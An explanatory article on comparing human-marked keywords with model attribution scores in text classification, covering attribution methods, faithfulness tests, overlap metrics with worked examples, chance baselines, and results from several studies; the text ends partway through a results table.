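# Comparing Human-Marked Keywords with Model Attributions as a Test of Human-Like Reasoning

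## What are human-marked keywords and model attributions?

Much of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, consists of labeling texts, such as marking a review as positive or negative or a claim as true or false. People who label texts by hand can also mark the words that led them to the label. Researchers mostly call these human-marked keywords "rationales". For models, they use attribution methods, which score each word of the input by how much it influenced the output. They then compare the words that people marked with the words that scored high, and often treat a large overlap as a sign that the model reasons as people do.

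A one-line film review will do as an example: "Fortunately, they managed to do it in an interesting and funny way." Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, showed this line to their annotators, the people who labelled the data, as a sample of praise worth marking. Suppose a reader calls the review positive and marks "interesting" and "funny". Suppose a model calls it positive too, with a probability of 0.96, and an attribution method returns these scores:

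| Word | Reader's mark | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| funny | yes | 0.30 |
| fortunately | no | 0.12 |
| managed | no | 0.06 |
| interesting | yes | 0.05 |
| the other eight words | no | about 0 |

The reader and the model chose the same label, and both gave weight to "funny". But the model gave more weight to "fortunately" than to "interesting", which the label alone doesn't show. It may have done so because reviewers who use "fortunately" tend to be in a good mood.

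### How people mark keywords

Researchers usually collect human-marked keywords by asking annotators to highlight them in a text. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight words and phrases in film reviews that gave reasons to see or avoid the film. They told annotators to mark enough to make a convincing case but not to search for more, and allowed them to skim plot summaries. One of the three authors marked 1,800 reviews this way, averaging about 8.5 phrases per review.

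In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that instructions vary in ways that affect which words people mark. Some researchers ask for words that "justify" a label, while others ask for words that are "useful" or "essential". In one example, a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to "waste any more words on it". An annotator asked for sufficient evidence can mark only "extraordinarily horrendous", while one asked for all the evidence must also mark the refusal. Both annotations would be correct, but a model that relied on the refusal would match only the second.

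Some researchers ask for grades instead. In *Beyond the Hype* (2023), a radiologist gave each word in a set of medical texts a 1 if it strongly influenced the decision, 0.5 if it slightly influenced it and 0 if it made no difference. Researchers can also ask people to rank the words by importance, or derive a ranking from plain highlights if several people have marked the same text. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) averaged the marks of about eight annotators per film-review sentence, so that a word marked by six people ranks above a word marked by two, and then applied a cutoff of one half.

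Marking keywords is different from responding to a finished explanation. For *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), 50 crowdworkers saw sentences with a score on each word and rated, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The scores were random because the study was about how people read such displays. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), workers saw only the top words from an attribution method and had to guess the label. In both studies, people responded to an explanation of a decision they didn't make, whereas people who mark keywords explain their own decision without seeing any model output. Researchers can also reuse one set of marks for later models, while ratings need a new round of people each time.

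### How attribution methods score words

Models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers first have to turn token scores into word scores. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) gives each word the highest score among its pieces. Several families of methods produce the token scores.

A network turns each token into a list of numbers. The gradient measures how steeply the model's score for "positive" changes when those numbers change slightly, and a steeper slope means a higher attribution. A common variant, Gradient×Input, multiplies the slope by the numbers themselves. Another, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one.

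**Deletion** methods remove a word, such as "funny", run the model again and record how far its confidence falls. LIME, a widely used tool, makes many altered copies of the text and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers; the weights are the attributions. But a sentence with a word missing is no longer normal English, and the model may react to the gap itself. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) gives some evidence of this, though from only 30 examples. The rank correlation between one annotator's scores and the model's was 0.31 when the researchers deleted single words and 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical phrases.

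**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes the idea as averaging each player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend on the size of the group the player joins. With words as the players, the value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

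where *N* is the set of all *n* words, *S* is any group of words without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when it sees only *S*.

A two-word example shows how Shapley values can differ from deletion scores. Suppose a model gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.7 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4, so by deletion both words appear to favour "positive". The Shapley value of "not" is 0.3, the average of its contributions when it joins the empty text (−0.1) and when it joins "bad" (0.7). For "bad" the two contributions are −0.4 and 0.4, so its value is zero. The Shapley values add up to 0.3, which is the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one, whereas the deletion scores add up to 1.1. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards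 Transparent AI* that the computation required for Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. The twelve-word review above has 4,096 subsets. In practice, tools such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that fed into that layer, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and is designed to keep the total constant. The share that reaches each input token is that token's attribution.

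**Attention weights** set how much each token's representation draws on the others in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The model computes these weights anyway, so reading them off takes little extra work. But after a layer or two, each representation mixes in information from the rest of the text, so a large weight at the position of "funny" may have little to do with that word. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspect that this mixing is why attention weights are generally a poor guide to what a model relied on.

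Each family of attribution methods measures something slightly different, so there is no single list of "the model's important words". In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input.

### What a model names when asked

A much easier way to get keywords from a language model is to ask for them. Brandl and Eberle had four open-weight models classify a text and then, if the answer was right, list the words in it that supported the answer. *Beyond the Hype* did the same with GPT-3.5 and asked for the top three words. Such a self-explanation looks just like a human highlight, so it can be compared with human-marked keywords in the same way as an attribution. But an attribution is measured from the computation that produced the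 label, while a self-explanation is more text from the same model, and the words it lists may not be the ones that influenced the first answer.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attributes that models name as decisive with the attributes that their choices reveal. In control versions of a decision about drugs, models named an irrelevant attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, so the naming is not arbitrary. In a hospital setting, however, equalising an attribute changed which attribute models named more readily than it changed their choices, so a model's report can evidently change without its decision changing.

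Brandl and Eberle found that the highest attribution scores often fall on tokens with no meaning for a reader, such as the marker that opens the text. The model needs this marker for its internal processing, so the marker's high score may be correct even though no person could highlight it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two ways an explanation can be good, using definitions that later work has largely kept. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They illustrate the difference with a system in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Its explanations may sound right, but the training does not ensure that they describe the model. Jacovi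 and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Researchers measure plausibility either by overlap with human-marked keywords or by asking people directly, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. Faithfulness needs a test on the model, and the two standard ones work by deletion. Let *x* be the text, *r* the words under test, and *m* the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define

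$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the words in *r* are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when only those words are kept, and despite its name, it should be small. Suppose *r* is "funny" and "fortunately" in the film review. If removing them lowers the model's confidence from 0.96 to 0.58, comprehensiveness is 0.38. If the two words alone give a confidence of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.06, and the attribution passes both tests.

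Attributions are graded scores, so someone must choose how many words go into *r*. DeYoung and colleagues repeat the deletion with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also run the test on randomly scored tokens, since removing almost anything from a text has some effect. For one classifier on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 with LIME and 0.058 with random scores, while sufficiency was 0.093 with LIME and 0.330 with random scores.

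Human-marked keywords can be put through the same kind of test. Brandl and Eberle did this and found that the words in self-explanations were at least as faithful overall as the words people had marked. Both were better than the attribution methods at finding the first few words that mattered most. That last comparison slightly favored the human-marked and self-explained words, because the researchers sorted them by how much deleting them changed the model's output, while the attribution methods used their own rankings. When the self-explained words were in random order, the effect was weaker.

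### From training aid to score

Zaidan and colleagues first collected these marks in 2007 to get more out of each labelled review, because labelled data was expensive, and not to evaluate explanations. For every review they made copies, each with one marked phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than the original. The classifier was a support vector machine, which here scores a review by adding up a weight for each word. With weights *w*, original *x* and copy *v*, the requirement for a positive review is *w·x − w·v ≥ μ*, where *μ* is the required difference in score. Training allows some violations but penalises them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking phrases roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators who were timed, and the researchers wondered whether eye tracking could one day collect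 the same information without the extra work.

In a side experiment in the same work, a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained only on the text around them. The annotator had marked a lot of the useful evidence, but plenty remained in words that no one would think to highlight, and a good classifier will use that evidence.

Twelve years later, DeYoung and colleagues used the marks to evaluate models. Their ERASER benchmark put seven datasets, including the film reviews, into one format, with average text lengths from 16 to 4,761 tokens. It reports a model's accuracy and how well the words the model selects agree with the human-marked ones. DeYoung and colleagues call this agreement the simplest way to evaluate the selected words, but they added the deletion tests because agreement cannot establish that a model used those words.

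In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues expected that a classifier whose weights fit the annotator's marks would generalise better to new texts, provided the annotator was right. This idea also gives a reason to measure overlap in a model that was not trained on such marks. If the model is right for the reasons a person would give, people can probably guess how it will behave on texts they have not tried. A model that relies on "fortunately" may do well on thousands of reviews but still classify "Fortunately, it ends after ninety minutes" as positive.

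## How is the overlap between them calculated?

To calculate an overlap score, researchers first convert the human marks and the attributions to the same units, usually words. They merge the marks of several annotators into one set, keep only the words with the highest attributions, compare the two sets, and average the result over many texts. Each step has several reasonable methods, none of them standard. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluation metrics in their review into 41 groups and found no agreed protocol.

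An invented sentence will serve for the arithmetic: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout." It has ten words. A reader calls it positive and marks "acting", "superb" and "throughout". A model also calls it positive, and an attribution method gives these scores, with plus and minus signs left out for now:

| Rank | Word | Reader's mark | Size of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | yes | 0.40 |
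| 2 | thin | no | 0.30 |
| 3 | but | no | 0.20 |
| 4 | acting | yes | 0.15 |
| 5 | plot | no | 0.10 |
| 6 | throughout | yes | 0.05 |
| 7–10 | the, is, the, is | no | 0 |

### The scores

Several scores compare two sets of words, so they need a cutoff. Suppose the researcher takes the model's top three words (*k* = 3). The model's set *M* is then "superb", "thin" and "but". The reader's set *H* is "acting", "superb" and "throughout", so the two sets share one word, "superb".

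**Token F1** combines precision, the share of the model's words that the reader marked, with recall, the share of the reader's words that the model selected:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|H\cap M|}{|H|+|M|}$$

Precision and recall are both 1/3 here, so F1 is 0.33. F1 is high when a model selects most of the marked words and few others. It doesn't count unmarked words that the model also leaves out, such as "the" and "is".

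**Intersection-over-union** (IoU) divides the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in at least one of the sets. That is 1/5, or 0.20. IoU is lower than F1 except when both are 0 or 1, but on a single text each can be calculated from the other, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

In the thresholded version, **IoU-F1**, DeYoung and colleagues compare whole spans (unbroken runs of words) and count a model's span as a match if its IoU with some human span is more than 0.5. They then calculate F1 from the matches. The reader's spans are "acting" and "superb throughout", and the model's are "thin but" and "superb". The best pair is "superb" and "superb throughout", with an IoU of exactly 0.5, so there is no match and the score is 0. A program that accepted "at least 0.5" would find one match among two spans on each side, and the score would be 0.50. Models score higher when their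 selections have roughly the same boundaries as the human spans, and a single word can determine whether short spans match.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines IoU-F1 in two ways. The main text describes the thresholded measure, but the formula in the appendix, 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), is token F1. The paper reports an IoU-F1 of 0.14 and a token F1 of 0.50 for one model, so its IoU-F1 values presumably come from the thresholded version.

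**Cohen's kappa** also counts agreement on the words that both sides left out, and then corrects for luck. The reader and the model agree on six of the ten words: both chose "superb" and both passed over five others. Observed agreement *p*ₒ is therefore 0.6. If each had picked three words in ten independently, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the words, which is the expected agreement *p*ₑ. So

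$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.60-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.05$$

**Average precision** needs no cutoff. For each word the reader marked, it takes the share of marked words in the model's ranking down to and including that word, then averages these shares. "Superb" comes first (1/1), "acting" fourth (2/4) and "throughout" sixth (3/6), so the average is 0.67. Marked words near the top of the ranking raise the score most.

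Average precision is one way to estimate the **area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC), which shows how precision changes as the selection grows from one word to the whole text. ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.62 on the same ranking.

A related measure, AUROC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. The model ranks 16 of the 21 such pairs in the example correctly, so AUROC is 0.76. This looks much better than an F1 of 0.33, mostly because the model gets credit for ranking every "the" and "is" at the bottom. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports the same pattern on real data, with AUROC above 0.7 on datasets where F1 is below 0.5.

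**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, compares two rankings of all the words and runs from −1 to 1. It suits graded human judgements, where a model should rank strongly influential words above slightly influential ones. If people only mark words yes or no, their ranking has just two levels, so a model that scores every word differently can't reach 1 even if it ranks all the marked words first. In the example, the correlation is 0.43.

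These scores can rank models differently. Muscato and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on human marks in several ways and correlated the scores across about ten versions. The correlation between token F1 and AUPRC was 0.50 on English posts and 0.65 on Portuguese comments, while the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 and 0.35. In one English pair, the classifier trained on every word that any annotator had marked scored slightly higher on token F1 than the one trained on majority marks (0.53 to 0.50), but much lower on AUPRC (0.24 to 0.75). The correlations are rough because there were so few versions, but the AUPRC gap in that pair is hard to explain as noise.

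### Chance level and human ceiling

An F1 of 0.33 means little until one knows what a random selection would get. Let the text have *n* words, of which the person marked *h*, and pick *k* words at random. Each pick has a probability of *h/n* of being a marked word, so the expected number of hits is *kh/n*. Putting this into the formula for F1 gives

$$E[F_1]=\frac{2}{k+h}\cdot\frac{kh}{n}=\frac{2kh}{n(k+h)}$$

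If the selection is as large as the human set (*k* = *h*), this reduces to *h/n*, the share of words that the person marked. In the example it is 0.30, so the model is barely above chance. The other scores have chance levels of their own:

| Score | Model | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.50 |
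| Rank correlation | 0.43 | 0 |

The model scores at or near chance on the set-based measures but clearly above chance on the ranking measures. Both results are correct, because the model's top three words match the human-marked keywords poorly, but it still ranks "acting" and "throughout" above the function words, and only the ranking measures count that.

Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 for this reason: F1 depends on the share of selected words and takes no account of random agreement. When both sides select the same number of words, kappa is simply F1 rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1:

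$$\kappa=\frac{F_1-h/n}{1-h/n}$$

A random baseline has to be matched to the method being tested. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the baseline picks as many tokens per text as the explanation method does on average. Even so, a baseline that picks at random from all words is easy to beat. Five words in the example have some content of their own: "plot", "thin", "acting", "superb" and "throughout". Three random picks from those five have an expected F1 of 0.60, so a rule that only skips function words would easily beat the model without any information about the model or the film.

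At the other end of the scale, people don't match each other perfectly, so 1 is not a realistic target. Suppose a second reader marks "acting is superb". This reader shares two words out of three with the first, an F1 of 0.67, which can serve as the human ceiling. The rescaled score is then

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.33-0.30}{0.67-0.30}\approx 0.09$$

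On this scale, 0 is a random selection and 1 is as close as another person gets. The model scores about 0.1. If the ceiling is close to the chance level, the formula greatly exaggerates tiny differences between models, so the three raw numbers are worth reporting as well.

The ceiling also depends on how one measures it. If a third reader marks only "superb", the average F1 between pairs of readers is 0.56. But if each reader is compared with the majority set, "acting" and "superb", the average is 0.76, because each reader's own vote helped to form the majority. DeYoung and colleagues used the second method for several datasets in their benchmark, so those human figures are somewhat too high. Comparing each person with the majority of the *others* avoids this problem, and the model should be scored against the same reference as the people.

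### What moves the score

**The size of the selection.** The cutoff of three words was arbitrary, and other cutoffs give quite different results for the same ranking:

| Words selected | F1 | Chance F1 | IoU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0 |

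Selecting the entire sentence gets a higher F1 than selecting the model's top three words.

Researchers set the cutoff in different ways. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) takes as many top-ranked words as people marked. This makes precision, recall and F1 equal, and it means the model isn't tested on how many words it selects. *ICE* (2026) takes the top 20% of tokens in every text, which is two words in the example. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) applies a threshold to the scores for images, keeping features that score more than one standard deviation above the mean. That rule would also select two words in the example. For text, it adds words from the top of the ranking until the model reaches 85% confidence on those words alone. If the model needs only a few words to get there, recall will be low when people marked whole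 sentences.

**Text length and the share of words marked.** Suppose the review continues with 90 words of plot summary that neither the reader nor the model selects. F1 is still 0.33 and IoU still 0.20, but chance F1 falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and kappa rises from 0.05 to 0.31. The rise in kappa is fair, because the model has also avoided 90 irrelevant words. But since chance F1 depends on text length, F1 scores from one-line reviews and news articles are not comparable, even when they are equal. Chance F1 also rises with the share of words marked. If people mark six words in ten, a random selection of the same size already has an F1 of 0.60 on average.

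The wording of the instructions can change this share. In the study by Eberle and colleagues, annotators read short biographies and marked the words that showed the person's occupation. They marked about eight words on average when asked, for example, why someone was a nurse, but only about four when asked why the person was a nurse *rather than* a physician. For texts of equal length, marking half as many words halves the chance level.

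**Sub-word tokens.** Suppose the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "superb" into "sup" and "erb", and both pieces score high. The text now has eleven tokens, four of them marked. The model's top four are "sup", "erb", "thin" and "but", so F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.50, although "superb" is still the only word that both the model and the reader picked. Long or rare words, which people often mark, are the most likely to split. Taking the highest score among a word's pieces, as Eberle and colleagues do, avoids this double counting. Adding up the scores instead favours long words, and averaging them can hide one strong piece among weak ones.

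**Prompt tokens.** A language model reads the review together with an instruction and formatting tokens, and attribution often falls on these additions, as Brandl and Eberle found. If two such tokens rank above everything else, "superb" drops to third place, "acting" to sixth and "throughout" to eighth. Average precision falls from 0.67 to 0.35. F1 with *k* = 3 doesn't change, but one more such token would push "superb" out of the top three and reduce F1 to zero. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by scoring only the passage, excluding special tokens and instruction text. The remaining words are then ranked fairly, but the score covers only the attribution that fell on the passage, which may be a small part of the total.

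When an answer is several tokens long, a generative model has a separate set of attributions for each token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* uses the set with the highest AUPRC. Picking the highest score also raises the result for random rankings, so the chance level has to be calculated by picking the best of the same number of random rankings.

**Signs.** Many attribution methods give negative scores to words that count against the label. In the example, "thin" probably has a score of −0.30 because it pushes the model towards "negative". The table above ranked words by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so "thin" came second. If the researcher drops negative scores, the top three become "superb", "but" and "acting", and F1 doubles to 0.67. Ferret has a setting that replaces negative scores with zero. Whether to use it depends on what the annotators had to mark. If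 they marked reasons for the label, only positive scores are comparable. If they marked everything that affected their judgement, a careful reader would have marked "thin" too, so dropping it from the model's list would be a mistake.

**Merging annotators.** A majority vote among the example's three readers selects "acting" and "superb". The union, which includes every word that anyone marked, is "acting", "is", "superb" and "throughout". With matched cutoffs, the model's F1 is 0.50 in both cases, but chance is 0.20 for the majority set and 0.40 for the union, so kappa is 0.38 for the majority set and 0.17 for the union. Muscato and colleagues also use the averaged marks without a cutoff, which are 1 for "superb", 0.67 for "acting" and 0.33 for "is" and "throughout". This only works with scores that accept graded values.

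People tend to mark phrases, while attributions are often scattered over single words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, built a classifier that scores words for relevance as it labels the text. They state that they made each word's score spread to its neighbours because long spans match human marks better. A method with smoothing can therefore score higher than one without it because of how people highlight text.

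**Averaging.** One can calculate F1 for each text and take the mean (macro-averaging), or add up the hits and selections across all texts and calculate F1 once (micro-averaging). Suppose the second text in a dataset is a long review with 30 marked words, and the model's top 30 words include 24 of them, for an F1 of 0.80. The macro-average of the two texts is 0.57, while the micro-average is 0.76, because the long review supplies most of the words. Ferret offers both. It also gives an IoU of 0 to a text where both selections are empty, although one could just as well call that perfect agreement.

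Brandl and Eberle average only over texts that the model classified correctly, because a person's reasons for labelling a text "positive" don't help assess why a model labelled it "negative".

### Overlap and correctness together

Leaving out the errors also discards information, because a wrong answer based on the right words is a different problem from a wrong answer based on irrelevant ones. Boggust and colleagues keep both kinds of answer and sort them into eight cases. They use IoU, precision (which they call saliency coverage) and recall (ground truth coverage):

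| Overlap | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Low precision, high recall | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The text examples come from beer reviews, where a model predicts the reviewer's rating of the aroma and the human marks cover the sentences about aroma. In a sufficient-subset case, the model correctly predicted a strongly positive rating from "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla", a few words within a longer marked passage. In a sufficient-context case, its prediction was also correct, but the important word was "zilch", which the reviewer had written about the taste. The model had apparently learned that people who dislike the taste of a beer tend to dislike its smell. In a distractor case,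 a similar association led to an error. The aroma sentence was favourable, but the model relied on "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" from elsewhere in the review and predicted a low rating.

The cases are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. IoU cannot be higher than recall, so every sufficient-subset case with very low recall also has a low IoU. An analyst needs the precision to distinguish such a case from sufficient context. The marks also cover whole sentences, including words like "the", so low recall may be due more to the marks than to the model.

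Sorting does help people find things, though. A researcher who had already studied these beer models by reading an unsorted file studied them again using the eight cases. The researcher quickly noticed that the single word "beautiful" was enough for a correct prediction about a beer's appearance, and also found reviews in which the human marks were incomplete or wrong.

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) averages the overlap over a dataset to get a single figure for the whole model, which it reports next to accuracy. Besides IoU, it uses the Pointing Game, which tests only whether the highest-scoring feature lies inside the human-marked area. In the film sentence, that feature is "superb", which is marked, so the score is 1, against a chance level of 0.30.

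One experiment tested this on image classifiers, using pictures of handwritten digits with a coloured square added. One model learned from pictures in which the square's colour indicated the digit, and another from pictures with random colours. On test pictures where the colour matched the digit, both were over 98% accurate. But the top-scoring pixel lay on the digit in 70% of pictures for the second model and in only 5% for the first. When the colours were random, the first model's accuracy fell to 46%. The overlap score had shown which model was faulty without anyone having to suspect the square beforehand.

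Another experiment shows that the overlap depends on which part of the face is used as the human reference. Three models detected smiles with 92% to 93% accuracy. The top-scoring point was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one model but in only 0.2% for another, where it was on the nose more often than on any other feature. With the mouth as the only reference, the second model would seem to rely on irrelevant evidence, yet a smile also changes the rest of the face. For all three models, the top point was on the skin in over 99% of pictures. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the skin's large area, which raises the chance level.

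Bang and colleagues also compared 195 image models. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with a simple gradient method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the models, so a score of 0.2 would be among the best with the gradient method but among the worst with Grad-CAM. The choice between IoU and the Pointing Game mattered much less, because the two ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90). Transformers scored lower than older networks, partly because the gradient method gives blocky maps for them, so the difference may not reflect what the models use. Models with higher overlap did not perform better when they had to learn a new set of image categories from one example each.

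### The expected direction of influence

All the scores so far compare a model with the reasons people give for their *own* judgement. Importance Alignment, the measure used in *To What Extent Do Human Explanations of Model Behavior Align with Actual Model Behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020), instead compares it with what people expect the *model* to do. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had written examples to fool a model, and each time they succeeded, they explained in a sentence or two why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

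Such an explanation implies that words supporting the correct label should push the model towards it and have positive attributions, while words that the annotator thinks misled the model should have negative ones. For the film sentence, an annotator might write that the superb acting makes the review positive but that "thin" could mislead a model. The expected values are then +1 for "acting", "superb" and "throughout", −1 for "thin" and 0 for the rest.

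The model's attributions are −0.30 for "thin" and positive for the other words, and their correlation with these expectations is 0.76. If "thin" had a score of +0.30, so that it counted as praise, the correlation would be 0.07. A signed comparison thus separates a model that behaves as expected from one that reverses the sign of a word's score. Without the signs of the attributions and the expectations, the correlation is 0.64 for both models.

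Prasad and colleagues dropped the signs and used absolute values because the explanations in their data mixed the two kinds of reason without marking which words belonged to which. Their results therefore show whether the expected words were influential, but not whether those words pushed the prediction in the direction people expected. They suggest collecting the two kinds of explanation separately in future.

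Their calculation has a good answer to the problem of weak random baselines. For each example they correlate the model's attributions *I* with the importance values from the annotator's explanation *e*, and then with those from an explanation *e*ᴿ that someone wrote for a different example. They transform both correlations *r* so that they can be averaged, subtract the second from the first, average over the dataset *D* and transform back:

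$$\Delta A=\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[\operatorname{artanh} r(I,e)-\operatorname{artanh} r(I,e^{R})\big]\right)$$

If a model always gives high scores to certain positions or common words, both correlations go up and the difference stays the same. A random selection of words would not control for that.

The result still depended on how the researchers turned written explanations into importance values. The simplest way was to count a word as important if it appeared in the explanation and was not a function word. For 60 examples, three of the researchers also read each explanation and marked the words they believed the annotator had in mind. On those examples, the alignment of one model, BERT-base, was 0.21 with the first method and 0.39 with the second.

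## How closely do models and people agree on what matters?

Agreement between models and people depends heavily on the task. The words that language models give as their reasons (self-explanations) match human-marked keywords moderately well on single sentences from film reviews, but often only a little better than chance on long articles and disputed claims. One study found that attributions matched people's keywords better than self-explanations did, and another found that they matched much worse, largely because the two studies were set up differently.

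### Marked words and named words

Brandl and Eberle tested Gemma3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, four fairly small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. The models judged whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, whether news articles contained signs of forced labour, and whether Wikipedia excerpts supported or contradicted claims about climate change.

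For the reviews and articles, a second prompt asked for the evidence after each correct classification, as a limited number of single words for the reviews and as passages of any length for the articles. For the climate claims, the models picked out evidence before they judged the claim, as the annotators had done. Brandl and Eberle then calculated Cohen's kappa between the model's words and the averaged human marks for each text and took the mean. The ranges below run from the lowest model to the highest:

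| Task | Tokens per text | Classification score (macro F1) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | about 20 | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Articles: excessive overtime | about 945 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Articles: physical and sexual violence | about 945 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Articles: abusive conditions | about 945 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Articles: abuse of vulnerability | about 945 | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
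| Climate claims | about 200 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

Some of the review sentences were also translated into Danish and Italian. Mistral's agreement with people fell to 0.32 on the Danish sentences and 0.31 on the Italian ones, and Gemma3's fell to 0.33 on the Danish ones. Both models still classified nearly all of these sentences correctly.

Text length explains only part of the drop. The four kinds of forced-labour evidence come from the same collection of articles, yet agreement on overtime was up to three times as high as on vulnerability. Overtime has obvious keywords, such as "hours" and "day". The words people marked most often for vulnerability included "work", "workers" and "children", which are common throughout the collection and could be evidence of almost anything in it.

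The human ceiling is very different for the two harder tasks. Three annotators marked the climate evidence, with an average pairwise kappa of only 0.36. Gemma3's kappa of 0.24 is two thirds of the human figure. In some excerpts, it is hard to say which words count as evidence. For example, one claim was that "the polar bear population has been growing", with no period or place given, and one of the excerpts retrieved for it mentioned bears but not polar bears.

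On forced labour, people agreed much better. Two annotators who marked the same 100 articles had an intersection-over-union of 0.73, or an F1 of about 0.84. If they marked only a small part of each article, kappa would be nearly as high. So human disagreement can't explain why the models scored between 0.12 and 0.48, unless the annotators' joint training gave them habits an outsider wouldn't share.

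Gemma3 had the highest agreement with people overall, but its average classification score on the forced-labour articles was 0.52, against 0.64 for Llama 3.1. The agreement comparison covers only correct answers, so each model was scored on a different set of articles. Gemma3's agreement may be higher because it was right mainly about articles with clear keywords.

An earlier version of the paper reported a kappa near zero between layer-wise relevance propagation and people on English reviews. The final version gives no kappa for this method but describes the highest-scoring tokens in the articles on vulnerability and violence. These included "Reuters", "CNN", the "By" before a reporter's name and pieces of web addresses. Among the top 5% of tokens in the vulnerability articles, formatting made up 32% for Mistral and 17% for Llama 3.1, compared with 2% to 3% of the tokens taken from human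 marks. People had marked passages about what happened to someone, such as "One year I was pregnant". The words that models named were closer in style to the human ones but included more organisations, places and figures.

### A study in which attributions did better

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on an earlier generation of models and concluded that attributions are usually closer to people's markings. They used three datasets. e-SNLI is a natural language inference dataset, in which the model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against a passage of evidence. The third is the set of medical workers' biographies that Eberle and colleagues had people mark.

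The researchers asked each model for as many words as people had marked and took the same number from each attribution method. The methods were attention weights, the plain gradient and Gradient×Input. The table gives F1 for the self-explanation and for the best of the three methods:

| Model and source of words | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
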